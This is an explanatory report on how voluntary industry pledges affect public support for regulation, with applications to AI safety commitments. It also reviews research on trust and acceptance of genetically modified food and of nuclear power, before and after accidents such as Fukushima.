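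Researchers use the term *crowding out* when support for law falls because companies already seem to be dealing with the problem. If this happens with AI, a company could reduce demand for oversight just by looking competent and busy. Researchers have mostly tested the idea on environmental problems, with conflicting results.

### When a whole industry joins in

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argued that companies can use modest self-regulation to head off much stricter laws. They ran experiments on six issues: plastic packaging, overfishing of bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may kill bees, and wind turbines that kill birds.

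Participants first read an argument for and against a strict rule and said whether they supported it. For plastic packaging, the rule was a government ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink. Participants then read about a voluntary effort by companies and answered the same question again.

The voluntary effort varied in whether all the companies took part or only half, and in whether the change they made was substantial or modest. In the plastic example, companies used containers with at least 70% recycled content or at least 30%, when most used less than 10%. For each issue, participants read about both full and half participation, in random order.

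The table shows how much support for the strict rules changed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each figure is an average across the three issues that each person considered.

| | All companies, substantial change | All companies, modest change | Half of companies, substantial change | Half of companies, modest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | −20 | −14 | −3 | −2 |
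| 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition | −18 | −11 | −1 | 0 |
| 923 government officials | −12 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

A modest change by every company reduced support for regulation far more than a substantial change by half of them, even among environmental activists. Malhotra and colleagues also surveyed 1,708 members of the American public, who wanted less regulation when companies acted, especially when all of them did. Unlike the activists, the public did not distinguish between substantial and modest changes.

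A later experiment with 608 officials varied the share of companies taking part from 50% to 100%. Support fell by about 3 points at 50% participation, 1 point at 55%, 5 points at 75%, 8 points at 95% and 13 points at 100%. The last 5% of companies therefore made about as much difference as the first 75%, although the estimates for each step are imprecise with a sample of this size.

These shifts could matter a lot in politics. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations in which supporters of strict regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies made modest changes, and 4% when all made substantial ones. Presumably the drop is so steep because a shift of 10 or 20 points is enough to decide a contest between evenly matched sides.

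### Is it reasonable to change your mind?

These experiments presented the companies' improvements as fact, so participants didn't have to judge whether the companies would keep their word. In the wind power example, participants read that the companies' changes reduced bird deaths by either 60% or 25%. It could then be sensible to support a ban less strongly. If turbines in risky areas would otherwise kill 1,000 birds, a ban would save 1,000 when companies do nothing but only 400 once they have cut deaths by 60%, while sacrificing the same amount of clean power.

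The public's indifference to the size of the change is harder to defend. If companies cut bird deaths by only 25%, a ban would still save another 750 birds. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide "greenwashing", or exaggerating how much good a company does for the environment, may work because people care more about how many companies take part than about what they do.

The order of the scenarios also affected the results. Audubon supporters who read about full participation first hardly reacted to half participation, presumably because it seemed weak by comparison. Among those who read about half participation first, it reduced support by 6 points when the change was substantial and by 3 points when it was modest. People who hear about a real pledge usually have no better version to compare it with, so partial participation may also reduce support somewhat. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra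 and colleagues reported crowding out "only when nearly all companies" took part. In the published article, they reported it "most strongly" when all did, which fits the results better.

People who are asked the same question twice might also take it as a hint to change their answer. To check, Malhotra and colleagues ran two further experiments in 2018, on tuna and insecticides, with about 2,000 Americans in each. Some participants gave their opinion only after reading about the companies' efforts. The effects were nearly the same as among people who answered twice, so repetition probably doesn't explain the original results.

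### When one company sets an example

A company's voluntary action can also increase support for a law, as Dana and Nadler (2019) found in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. They ran two studies of companies that adopt politically contested practices, such as selling cage-free eggs. They considered two competing predictions. People might think the private sector is handling the problem, or the company's decision might alert them to a problem that needs regulation. The effect of companies' announcements on support for legislation depended on people's political orientation.

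The laws in these studies would have required the practice the company had adopted, which may explain why the results differ from those of Malhotra and colleagues. People who learn that a large company can manage without caged hens have a reason to think a law against cages is practical. They have no similar reason to think the country could manage without plastic bottles when they learn that the bottles contain 30% recycled material.

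Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tried to explain the conflicting results. (ESG, short for "environmental, social and governance", is a label for companies' efforts to behave responsibly.) They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans and registered their plans in advance.

In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges to reduce plastic waste, and others didn't. Some also read that Coca-Cola supported or opposed a proposed law that would add a refundable deposit to the price of bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law.

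Participants who read about the pledges thought Coca-Cola was more moral and credible, but this didn't make them more likely to adopt its position on the law. Similarly, a safety campaign could improve an AI developer's reputation without changing anyone's views on regulation.

Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to make opinions as easy to change as they could. They chose the issue of the insecticides that may kill bees, where many people have no firm view and Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out. Participants read about efforts by the retailer Walmart, which were described as having the support of the environmental group Friends of the Earth to make them more credible. All participants also read arguments against regulation, so that they would feel free to oppose it.

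Support for regulation was about 3 points higher out of 100 among people who read about Walmart's efforts than among people who didn't. When the same people answered before and after reading, their support rose by about 5 points. Kim and colleagues describe the 3-point difference as about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small. By the same measure, the 14-point fall among Audubon supporters would be about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

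### How much do the studies conflict?

The Coca-Cola and Walmart results contradict the earlier experiments less than they seem to. Each was about a single company, and Malhotra and colleagues had also found little crowding out when much of the industry did not take part.

But Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of full participation and found no significant effect in the full sample. When they looked only at people who passed a manipulation check (a question that tests whether the information in an experiment registered as intended), support fell by less than 2 points, and the drop was only marginally significant.

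It's not clear why the effect almost vanished. Malhotra and colleagues collected most of their data between 2013 and 2016. Companies now advertise their good works so widely that people may already assume an industry is doing something, and so learn little from a description of its efforts. The effect may also be larger among activists and officials, whom Kim and colleagues didn't study. Still, the failed replication is a good reason to doubt that ordinary voters lose much interest in regulation whenever an industry regulates itself.

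*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Researchers offered people in Switzerland the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a referendum on a climate law. The offer didn't reduce their support for climate regulation, measured by donations and voting intentions, and may have raised it slightly. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. But these people were acting themselves, which may feel quite different from hearing that a company has acted.

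### Two effects that can cancel out

Kim and colleagues suggest that voluntary efforts change several beliefs at once, with some changes raising support for regulation and others lowering it. They found signs of two such effects in the Walmart experiment.

- **The problem seems to be on its way to being fixed.** People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to believe this, and people who believed it supported regulation less.
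- **Regulation seems more feasible.** People who read about the efforts thought Walmart less likely to oppose new rules, and people who thought so supported regulation more.

If the two effects are equally strong, average support won't change, even though the company's efforts have influenced what people believe.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. Kim and colleagues chose at random who read about Walmart, but they couldn't control who believed the problem was being fixed. People who dislike regulation might be quicker to believe it.

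Which of the two effects is stronger may depend on who acts and what the law would do. When a whole industry acts and the proposed law is a ban, the problem may seem largely solved, while the ban seems no more practical. When one company adopts a practice that the law would require of everyone, most of the problem remains and the law seems easier to follow. This would explain the main results except the failed repeat.

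### Would AI safety pledges have the same effect?

No published experiment appears to have shown people AI companies' safety pledges and then measured their support for AI regulation. In the closest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. This shows that support for AI regulation can fall when a problem seems smaller. But the study tested messages about AI's impact rather than pledges, which only describe what a company intends to do.

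In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*, which Ipsos published the following month, reports that most Americans supported companies making such commitments and thought they would make a good future with AI more likely. Most also thought the agreements should be more than voluntary. People can evidently welcome a pledge and still want a law. Similarly, when AI Policy Institute polls make people choose, most prefer government-led standards to company-led ones. But the Ipsos poll had no comparison group that hadn't heard about the commitments, so it can't show whether they made people want a law more or less.

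AI pledges also take more skill to keep than the environmental ones. A fishing company needs no special expertise to stay out of 40% of the waters where tuna live. An AI company that promises to keep its models from helping terrorists needs to know how, and perhaps nobody knows how to do that reliably. The pharmacist will feel that the problem is being handled only if she thinks the company is able and willing to keep its promise. Crowding out should therefore be strongest among people who rate developers highly on both competence and good faith.

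There may not be many people who think companies are handling the problem. Few Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey trusted an AI's creators to keep control of it, or trusted AI companies to put safety over profits. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults by the survey company Verasight, only 9.1% thought that the regulations AI companies propose are primarily designed to protect the public. Many of the others may see a pledge from an AI company as public relations.

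Telling people that companies behave responsibly could even backfire. In *Selfish Corporations*, Colonnelli, Gormsen and McQuade (2023) surveyed Americans about government bailouts of large companies and found widespread "big business discontent", a feeling that corporations should behave better. Positive messages about corporate responsibility sometimes reduced support for bailouts, perhaps by reminding people of what they disliked about the companies. The survey was about bailouts rather than regulation, so the same messages might not have made people want stricter rules.

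A pledge might also make regulation seem more feasible, depending on what the companies do next. If they promise to let outsiders test their models, a law requiring outside tests may look like a small step. But if they then lobby against that law, people will have little reason to expect it to pass easily. An experiment on AI would need to tell participants the companies' position on the law, as Kim and colleagues did with Coca-Cola.

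Even strong crowding out would leave a lot of support for some measures. In the later experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, the share of officials backing regulation fell by 11 percentage points when all companies took part. The same fall would reduce support for mandatory safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll from 86% to 75%. But it would reduce the share of Americans who told Gallup that the US government should create the rules for companies from 54% to 43%, which is less than a majority. So crowding out is more likely to affect who writes the rules, or how strict they are, than whether most people want rules at all.

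### How well have AI companies kept their promises?

If pledges do reduce demand for law, it matters whether companies keep them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, audited the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 and gave them an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, at 13%.

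Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 specific actions, such as having outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities. A company earned a point for each action that its public documents showed it had taken by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the points, and the whole team settled the rest. Some of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, one of which asks companies to "empower" their safety teams.

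A score of 52% doesn't mean that companies broke 48% of their promises, because they had mostly not promised to publish evidence and may have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scores could also be too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce such material. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions worked against it.

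The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced AI, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged about 40%. A newspaper reader who learned only that 16 leading companies had signed would not know about this difference. Members of the public in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues paid attention to how many companies took part and ignored how much they did. The signatories also included no Chinese developers, so people who worry about a global race to build AI might not see the list as the whole industry taking action.

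All 16 companies in the audit reported what their models can do, which helps to sell them. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy them. The companies' average score for protecting them was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Someone who judges developers by what they publish will find plenty of evidence that they can build powerful AI, but much less that they can keep it secure.

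## What did genetically modified food show about trust and acceptance?

AI companies' safety pledges are only a few years old, but researchers have been asking what people think of the makers of genetically modified (GM) food since the 1990s. Scientists create GM crops by altering a plant's genes, for example to help it resist insects. The pharmacist can't check a seed company's safety research any more than she can check an AI company's, so researchers expected trust in the people behind the food to matter a lot to whether the public accepted it. People with more trust do tend to accept GM food more readily, but it is much less clear that trust is the reason.

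### The standard model

Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, tested the model that most later studies have used. In this model, trust in the institutions that use gene technology affects acceptance only indirectly, by raising perceived benefit and lowering perceived risk. The model fitted the answers of 1,001 Swiss citizens aged 18 to 74 very well, and it worked for both men and women. Women trusted the institutions more than men did, but they expected less benefit and accepted the technology less. Something other than trust was therefore lowering women's expectations, which is consistent with the model.

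### Companies, regulators and the science

The Chinese survey by Hu and colleagues extended this model by measuring three kinds of trust separately. These were trust in industry (food, agricultural and pharmaceutical companies), trust in public bodies (the national food regulator, public research institutions and the public health institute), and trust in the science, meaning the belief that scientists know enough about the effects of genetically modified food.

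The last column of the table shows estimates of how much each kind of trust contributes to acceptance, which was mainly willingness to buy the food. Each estimate combines the statistically significant links in the model.

| Trust in | Average (1 to 7) | Link with perceived risk | Link with perceived benefit | Implied link with acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public bodies | 5.26 | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.32 | 0.18 |
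| Industry | 4.08 | −0.07 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.03 |
| The science | 2.85 | −0.36 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.17 |

Trust in public bodies contributed far more to acceptance than trust in industry did. People who trusted public bodies expected more benefit from the food, which made them more willing to buy it and made it seem less risky. They also tended to trust industry more, perhaps because they thought the regulator was making companies follow the rules, but this added only about 0.02 to the total effect on acceptance.

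Hu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of trust work differently, with trust in industry lowering perceived risk and trust in public bodies raising perceived benefit. The claim about benefit is well supported, but the claim about risk is weaker because the two links with perceived risk (−0.07 and −0.01) are so similar that chance could explain the difference.

They also suggest that the two routes reflect different beliefs. Earlier studies in the United States and Japan had found that people trust government largely for its knowledge and expertise, and industry for its honesty and concern for the public. On this reading, a regulator's competence makes people expect more benefit, while a company's good faith makes them see less risk. But the Chinese survey measured only how much people trusted each organisation, so it can't show whether they were thinking of competence or good faith.

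Average trust in the science was low, which means that most respondents thought scientists' knowledge was incomplete. They could evidently trust the national food regulator while believing that nobody fully understood genetically modified food.

### Cause or consequence?

All of these results rest on the assumption that trust comes first. Suppose instead that the pharmacist already dislikes the idea of GM food because it seems unnatural. When she reads that a seed company has spent ten years testing a new maize, her dislike might lead her to suspect the company of hiding something, think the risks are high and doubt the benefits. A survey would find that she had low trust, high perceived risk and low acceptance, as Siegrist's model predicts, but her attitude would have caused her low trust.

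Eiser, Miles and Frewer made this argument about food technologies in 2002. Poortinga and Pidgeon then compared the two explanations in *Trust in risk regulation* (2005), using three datasets on the British public. They call Siegrist's kind of model the "causal chain account" and the alternative the "associationist view".

The two explanations predict different patterns of answers. If trust affects acceptance only by changing how much risk and benefit people see, then among people who see the same risks and benefits, those with more trust should not be more accepting. If a general attitude shapes all the answers, then among people who like the food equally, those with more trust should not see less risk.

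Poortinga and Pidgeon conclude that people's trust in the regulation of GM food reflects how acceptable they find the food, rather than causing them to accept it. In their results, a general feeling that the food was good or bad accounted for much of the correlation among trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance.

A rough version of the same comparison is possible with the Chinese data, because Hu and colleagues also published the estimated correlation between each pair of beliefs. Trust in industry correlates at 0.32 with acceptance, and acceptance correlates at −0.76 with perceived risk. If a general attitude, measured here by acceptance, fully explained the correlation between trust in industry and perceived risk, that correlation would be 0.32 × −0.76 = −0.24, but it is −0.18.

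The published correlations imply that acceptance falls by 0.57 for each unit of perceived risk and rises by 0.40 for each unit of perceived benefit. If trust in industry affected acceptance only through these two perceptions, its correlation with acceptance would be (0.57 × 0.18) + (0.40 × 0.27) = 0.21, but the actual correlation is 0.32.

| Explanation | Correlation | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
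| Causal chain | Trust in industry and acceptance | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Causal chain | Trust in public bodies and acceptance | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| General attitude | Trust in industry and perceived risk | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| General attitude | Trust in industry and perceived benefit | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| General attitude | Trust in public bodies and perceived risk | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| General attitude | Trust in public bodies and perceived benefit | 0.20 | 0.42 |

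The general attitude predicts the correlations slightly better for trust in industry, but the causal chain predicts them clearly better for trust in public bodies, because people who trusted these bodies expected much more benefit than we would predict from their willingness to buy the food. So people's opinion of companies may mostly reflect how they feel about the product, while their opinion of regulators depends less on the product. But this is only one survey, and the calculation can't prove which belief came first, because a chain that ran backwards, from acceptance through perceived risk and benefit to trust, would predict the same correlations as Siegrist's.

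### Experiments and a statistical repair

Experiments are a better way to identify causes. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) reports one that varied the source of information about GM food. People's trust in the sources seemed to depend on what they already thought of the food, and that trust didn't change how they reacted to the information. Their attitudes also affected how they saw the source's motives. This is a problem for any company that hopes to win over sceptics by explaining its safety work, because they may take the explanation as further evidence that the company is trying to sell something.

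*Trust in Scientists and Food Manufacturers* (James, 2005) reports that two earlier experiments also found little or no effect of trust on support for biotechnology, while surveys had found a small positive effect. One would expect this pattern if much of the link in surveys came from a general attitude. But a few paragraphs of information from a source may not change anyone's trust, and an experiment that barely changes trust can't show much about its effects.

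James argued that the effect had seemed small because researchers had ignored the possibility that trust and support influence each other. He used data from telephone interviews with 1,067 Americans in 1997 and 1998. About three quarters of them supported using biotechnology in farming and food production. More than 90% had at least some trust in what university scientists said about biotechnology, compared with 55% for food manufacturers.

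He first predicted how likely people were to trust scientists or manufacturers from their other answers, such as whether they thought biotechnology would reduce world hunger and whether the industry could regulate itself. He then tested whether this predicted trust, rather than the trust people reported, was linked to support. He estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in trust in scientists raised support by 41%, and the same increase in trust in manufacturers raised it by nearly 23%.

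These figures are probably much too high. The method works only if the answers that predict trust are connected with support only through trust. But someone who expects biotechnology to reduce world hunger has a reason to support it, whatever she thinks of scientists, so James's predicted trust may be largely another measure of how much people like biotechnology. Support also can't rise by 41% from about three quarters, because it would exceed 100%. When he entered both kinds of trust together, trust in scientists was no longer significant, probably because the two predictions overlapped so much.

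A more moderate view is that trust and attitudes affect each other. Kelley, in *Beware of feedback effects among trust, risk and public opinion*, analysed five national surveys in Australia. Support for genetic modification came mainly from approval of its goals in food and farming, while trust in scientific authorities increased support and anxiety about risk reduced it. Kelley also offers a way to detect whether a general attitude is influencing trust. Whether a scientist is trustworthy is a question of fact, so a person's religion, politics or wish for cheaper food shouldn't affect the answer. If they do predict it, feelings about the technology have probably influenced trust, and a simple regression will give the wrong estimate of trust's effect.

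So the link between trusting AI companies and opposing a slowdown may partly reflect how much people like AI. Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust in AI technologies, which should reduce this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

### Why are Europeans more wary than Americans?

European consumers generally view GM food more negatively than North Americans do and are less willing to buy it, according to the review *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*. If trust causes acceptance, a difference in trust could explain this.

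*Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* supports this explanation, citing Priest and colleagues' idea of a "trust gap" between countries. Among people with similar knowledge, those who trust scientists, public authorities or manufacturers are more accepting of GM food, while those who trust environmental groups are less accepting. So the explanation could hold even if Europeans are no less trusting in general, because they might just trust different organisations.

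It's hard to tell from national averages whether confidence in regulators matters more than confidence in companies, as it seemed to in China. Countries differ in many ways besides trust, such as income, and there are few to compare. *Poorer European Countries are Less Concerned about Biotechnology than Richer Countries* (Siegrist, 2001) compares 17 European countries surveyed in 1996 and 1997. People in richer countries saw more risk in GM food (a rank correlation of 0.47 with national income per person) and were less likely to think that society should encourage it (−0.73). Siegrist suggests that people who are already well off gain less from a new food technology.

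Newspapers may also have contributed. Among the 12 countries with data on press coverage, richer countries had a larger share of articles that mentioned only the risks of biotechnology (a correlation of 0.79). People there may have read more bad news, and so trusted the industry less and seen more danger in its products.

Wealth can't explain the difference between Europe and the United States, though. The United States is richer than most of Europe, so if Siegrist's theory were right, Americans would be among the most wary. A theory about European trust also has to explain large differences within Europe. In *Japanese Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Food*, a survey of four countries, people in France and Japan were significantly more resistant than people in Britain and the United States to crops modified to tolerate herbicides, resist pests or contain more nutrients.

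European opinion may also have softened. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports that 63% of people in the European Union were worried about GM ingredients in 2005, 66% in 2010 and only 27% in 2019. But GM ingredients ranked seventh of 14 food worries in 2005, sixth of 17 in 2010 and eighth of 15 in 2019. They should have dropped much further down the list if people had lost most of their fear of GM food in particular, so a change in how the survey asked about worries is a more likely reason for much of the fall. Another review, *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*, puts reluctance about GM food at 60% in 2019, down from 66% in 2010. The 27% figure is therefore not good evidence that Europeans came to trust the industry.

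### The same scientists, different uses

Acceptance of gene technology depends heavily on what it is used for. In a 2010 European survey, 53% of respondents expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to improve life over the next 20 years, and 20% expected them to make it worse. Europeans were much less positive about GM food. Siegrist reports that people in Europe and the United States supported medical uses more than agricultural ones.

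The source of the gene matters too. Lusk and Rozan found that about 77% of Americans accepted transferring a gene from the same kind of plant, but only 53% accepted transferring many genes from different plants. The French figures were about 38% and 18%. A respondent's general trust in scientists presumably doesn't change between questions, so it can't explain why she accepts one transfer and rejects the other. It could still help explain why some people are more accepting in general, and Siegrist found that people who accepted one application tended to accept others.

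Gene editing is a newer set of techniques for making precise changes to an organism's DNA. In a survey of 2,016 Norwegian consumers, described in the same worldwide review, 68% were positive about using it to reduce pesticide use and prevent crop losses, and 65% were positive about using it to adapt crops to the climate. These questions named a benefit to society, which may have raised support regardless of what people thought of the developers. A respondent could also be positive about a crop that needs less pesticide and still want a regulator to approve it before farmers plant it.

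### Wanting a label

Few studies of GM food measured views on regulation separately from acceptance. One exception is *Determinants of reactions to gene technology*, by Pin, Gutteling and Kuttschreuter, which surveyed 1,010 Dutch people. Many were unwilling to buy GM food, many worried about abuse of the technology, and many wanted various groups to have a say in legislation and its enforcement. Trust in the authorities was an important predictor of people's reactions.

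Labelling is a mild form of oversight that people can want for different reasons. The pharmacist might want a label so she can avoid GM food. Or she might be happy to eat it but think that a company shouldn't decide what its customers get to know. In a poll that only measures support for mandatory labels, she would count as a supporter either way, so high support for labels is poor evidence that people reject the food.

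In James's American data, people who thought it wasn't worth labelling GM food were 19% more likely to trust food manufacturers than people who thought it was. People who thought the industry could regulate itself were also 19% more likely to trust manufacturers. Neither opinion was significantly linked to trust in university scientists, but people who thought current regulations were sufficient were about 5% more likely to trust those scientists. Trust in companies and trust in scientists therefore both went with less demand for oversight. The link may look weaker for scientists partly because so few people distrusted them.

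James used people's views on labelling to measure how competent they thought the industry was. He reasoned that people who aren't worried about its competence may see no need to distinguish GM food from other food. But people might also oppose labels because they think labels raise prices, or because they don't care what is in their food, so this result may not be about competence. A study that measures perceived competence by opposition to labels also can't test whether perceived competence reduces demand for labels.

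Labels don't necessarily put buyers off. In the Chinese survey, people's willingness to buy GM food averaged 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, and 3.37 if the packaging said it contained GM ingredients. Respondents may have imagined a label when they answered the first question, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the label seems to have made very little difference to people who were already fairly reluctant.

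The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's sold tomato paste labelled as genetically modified, and Nettleton (1999) reports that sales were brisk. Sainsbury's later announced that it would stop selling GM food. Nettleton, who was defending the technology, took this as proof that the campaigners calling for labels had really wanted a ban. That may have been true of the campaigners, but the shoppers who bought the paste were willing to eat GM food that was clearly labelled.

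## What did nuclear power show about confidence in experts, before and after accidents?

Research on nuclear power is a better guide than research on GM food to how a serious accident affects confidence in experts, because GM food has had no disaster like Chernobyl in 1986 or Fukushima in 2011. Trust in the people who run nuclear sites is closely linked to believing the sites are safe. Accidents reduce that trust by an amount that depends on where people live and what they thought beforehand.

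### Burying waste in Nevada

In the 1980s, the US Department of Energy planned to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in southern Nevada. Nuclear experts thought the risk was very low, but most Nevadans disagreed. Some commentators argued that if the department earned people's trust, they would worry less and stop opposing the site.

In *A Structural Model Analysis of Public Opposition to a High-Level Radioactive Waste Facility*, Flynn, Mertz and colleagues (1991) tested this idea on the 291 respondents who had answered every relevant question in an autumn 1989 telephone survey of 500 Nevadans. A Nevada state agency commissioned the work while the state and its residents were fighting the project. Of the 291 respondents, 86% would have voted against the site, and 85% favoured a new state law banning the disposal of such waste in Nevada.

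People who trusted the department more saw less risk (a coefficient of −0.82), but trust had no significant direct link with opposition. People who saw more risk were more opposed, partly because they feared that Nevada would become known as a nuclear dump and lose tourists. Expecting new jobs and public revenue made no significant difference. The journal version, published in 1992 as *Trust as a determinant of opposition to a high-level radioactive waste repository*, describes the same route from trust to perceived risk to opposition.

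A coefficient of −0.82 is very large. Trust is the only predictor of perceived risk in this model, so it accounts for about two thirds of the variation (0.82 squared is 0.67). Sjöberg's typical correlation of 0.3 would account for 9%. Part of the difference comes from the method, which estimates the beliefs behind people's answers and so removes some of the random error that weakens ordinary correlations. The questions probably contributed too. Most of those on trust and risk were agree-or-disagree statements, and Sjöberg found that this format makes the two look more closely linked. Half of the statements about accidents were also about whether the waste would stay contained or could be made safe, for example from terrorists. Someone who doubted the department's skill would naturally doubt this too, and the model would count her answer as perceived risk.

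The trust score combined competence with good faith, but Nevadans seem to have doubted the department's openness even more than its science. When asked separately, 59% disagreed that the department was providing "objective and scientifically sound studies", while 81% disagreed that it would promptly and fully disclose accidents and other serious problems. Similarly, Americans now rate AI scientists lower for trustworthiness than for competence.

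Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) asked about something closer to competence in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*. They surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that willingness to accept the site depended on how serious people thought the risk to future generations was, and on how much they trusted the department to manage the site safely. But managing a site safely also takes honesty, so this result doesn't isolate trust in the department's skill either.

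As with GM food, trust could also be a consequence of people's attitudes, and *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage* treats it that way. People who accepted a storage site had more trust in the authorities' information about it. Among people concerned about genetic harm from radiation, the odds of trusting that information were only about a fifth as high. These results fit the idea that fear reduces trust as well as the Nevada results fit the idea that trust reduces fear.

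### Skill and goodwill near a Chinese plant

Xiao, Liu and Feldman (2017) measured the two kinds of trust separately in *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)*. In 2014, they surveyed 491 people who lived or worked within 30 kilometres of the Qinshan plant in eastern China. About a quarter worked at the plant.

The measure of "competence trust" is unusually relevant to safety because respondents rated whether experts can supervise construction and remove dangers, whether the plant's operators can control the risks, and whether current science can evaluate those risks precisely. "Goodwill trust" covered whether information from the government and experts is objective and reliable, and whether operators would obey the government's orders in an accident. Only 25.7% trusted the operators' competence, and 18.6% trusted their goodwill.

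Xiao and colleagues conclude that competence trust and goodwill trust increase acceptance of nuclear power in different ways. People with more competence trust expected more benefit from it, and people with more goodwill trust saw less risk. Competence trust had no significant link with perceived risk. This pattern closely resembles what Ding and colleagues found about AI in China.

However, the Qinshan data can't really support this conclusion. In the initial model, each kind of trust could affect each perception, but none of the four links was statistically significant.

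| Link in the initial model | Coefficient | Standard error | Kept in the final model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence trust and perceived benefit | 0.92 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Competence trust and perceived risk | −2.27 | 2.09 | No |
| Goodwill trust and perceived benefit | −0.21 | 0.96 | No |
| Goodwill trust and perceived risk | 1.92 | 2.00 | Yes |

The standard errors are very large because people who scored high on one kind of trust nearly always scored high on the other. Xiao and colleagues then removed two of the links, and the remaining two became significant. But one of the links they removed, between competence trust and perceived risk, had the strongest statistical support of the four. The initial estimate for goodwill trust also had the opposite sign, so that more goodwill trust went with more perceived risk. If they had kept a different pair, they might have concluded that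 belief in competence, rather than goodwill, makes a plant seem safe.

The combined effect of the two is easier to estimate. In the initial model, goodwill trust rises by 0.99 points for each point of competence trust. If both rise together like this, perceived benefit rises by 0.92 − (0.99 × 0.21) = 0.71 points. Perceived risk falls by about 0.61 points, including 0.24 that comes from the higher perceived benefit. Acceptance rises by 0.67 for each point of benefit and falls by 0.61 for each point of risk, so the total increase is:

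(0.67 × 0.71) + (0.61 × 0.61) = 0.85

Trust of both kinds therefore went with much greater acceptance, and roughly half of this association came through perceived benefit. That share may be too high, because one benefit question asked whether respondents would agree to a local plant if there were an electricity shortage, which is almost the same as asking whether they accept the plant.

People didn't seem to need to trust nuclear operators to accept nuclear power in principle. 57% of respondents agreed with using it to generate electricity, more than twice the share who trusted the operators' competence, but only 24% accepted building a plant locally.

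### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic, a psychologist who also worked on the Yucca Mountain study, argued that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He saw conflict over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than as a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

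Bad news may deserve more weight than good news, because an accident is stronger evidence than a year without one. Suppose a competent operator has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and an incompetent one has a 10% chance. The pharmacist starts out thinking her local operator is equally likely to be either. After a safe year, she should put the chance that it is competent at 52%, since a safe year is only slightly more likely under a competent operator (99% against 90%). If there is an accident instead, she should put the chance at only 9%. It would then take about 24 safe years to bring her back to 50%.

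Her starting opinion matters too. If she had been 90% sure the operator was competent, the same accident would have left her 47% sure. Two people can therefore reason the same way about the same accident and still disagree afterwards.

People's existing opinions may also affect how they interpret news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found evidence in two surveys that both the type of news and people's initial trust in the nuclear industry or the food supply mattered. Slovic's claim is therefore incomplete, because people who already trust an industry may respond to bad news differently from people who don't.

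The asymmetry may also be weaker for skill than for honesty, because people give good performance a lot of weight when they judge ability, as the carbon capture research suggested. But a nuclear operator has few chances to impress people, because the best it can do is run for a year without incident. The same is true of an AI company's safety team, though not of the engineers who make its chatbots more capable.

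Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating structural models into research on the social amplification of risk*, found that the public's response to an accident also seems to depend on whether people think incompetent managers caused it and whether they see it as a sign of future danger. An accident that people blame on bad luck should damage their confidence in the managers less.

### Before and after Fukushima

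In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to a major accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Swiss researchers had surveyed people about nuclear power five months earlier, so they could ask the same people again after the accident.

Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, compared 790 people's answers from before and after an accident. After the accident, respondents had less trust, viewed nuclear power more negatively and were less willing to accept it. But their trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust afterwards. The relationships between the beliefs also stayed much the same. Trust was strongly linked to perceived risks and benefits, and both perceptions were linked to acceptance.

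A third survey followed in October 2011. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, report that acceptance fell moderately on average among the 463 people who answered all three surveys, and that their answers from different dates were highly correlated. Most early supporters therefore remained more supportive than most early opponents.

These surveys are good evidence of change because they followed the same people. But they measured trust in general, so the fall could reflect doubts about competence, honesty or both. The Swiss respondents were also judging nuclear power in their own country after an accident abroad, which is weaker evidence about the skill of Swiss operators than an accident in Switzerland would be.

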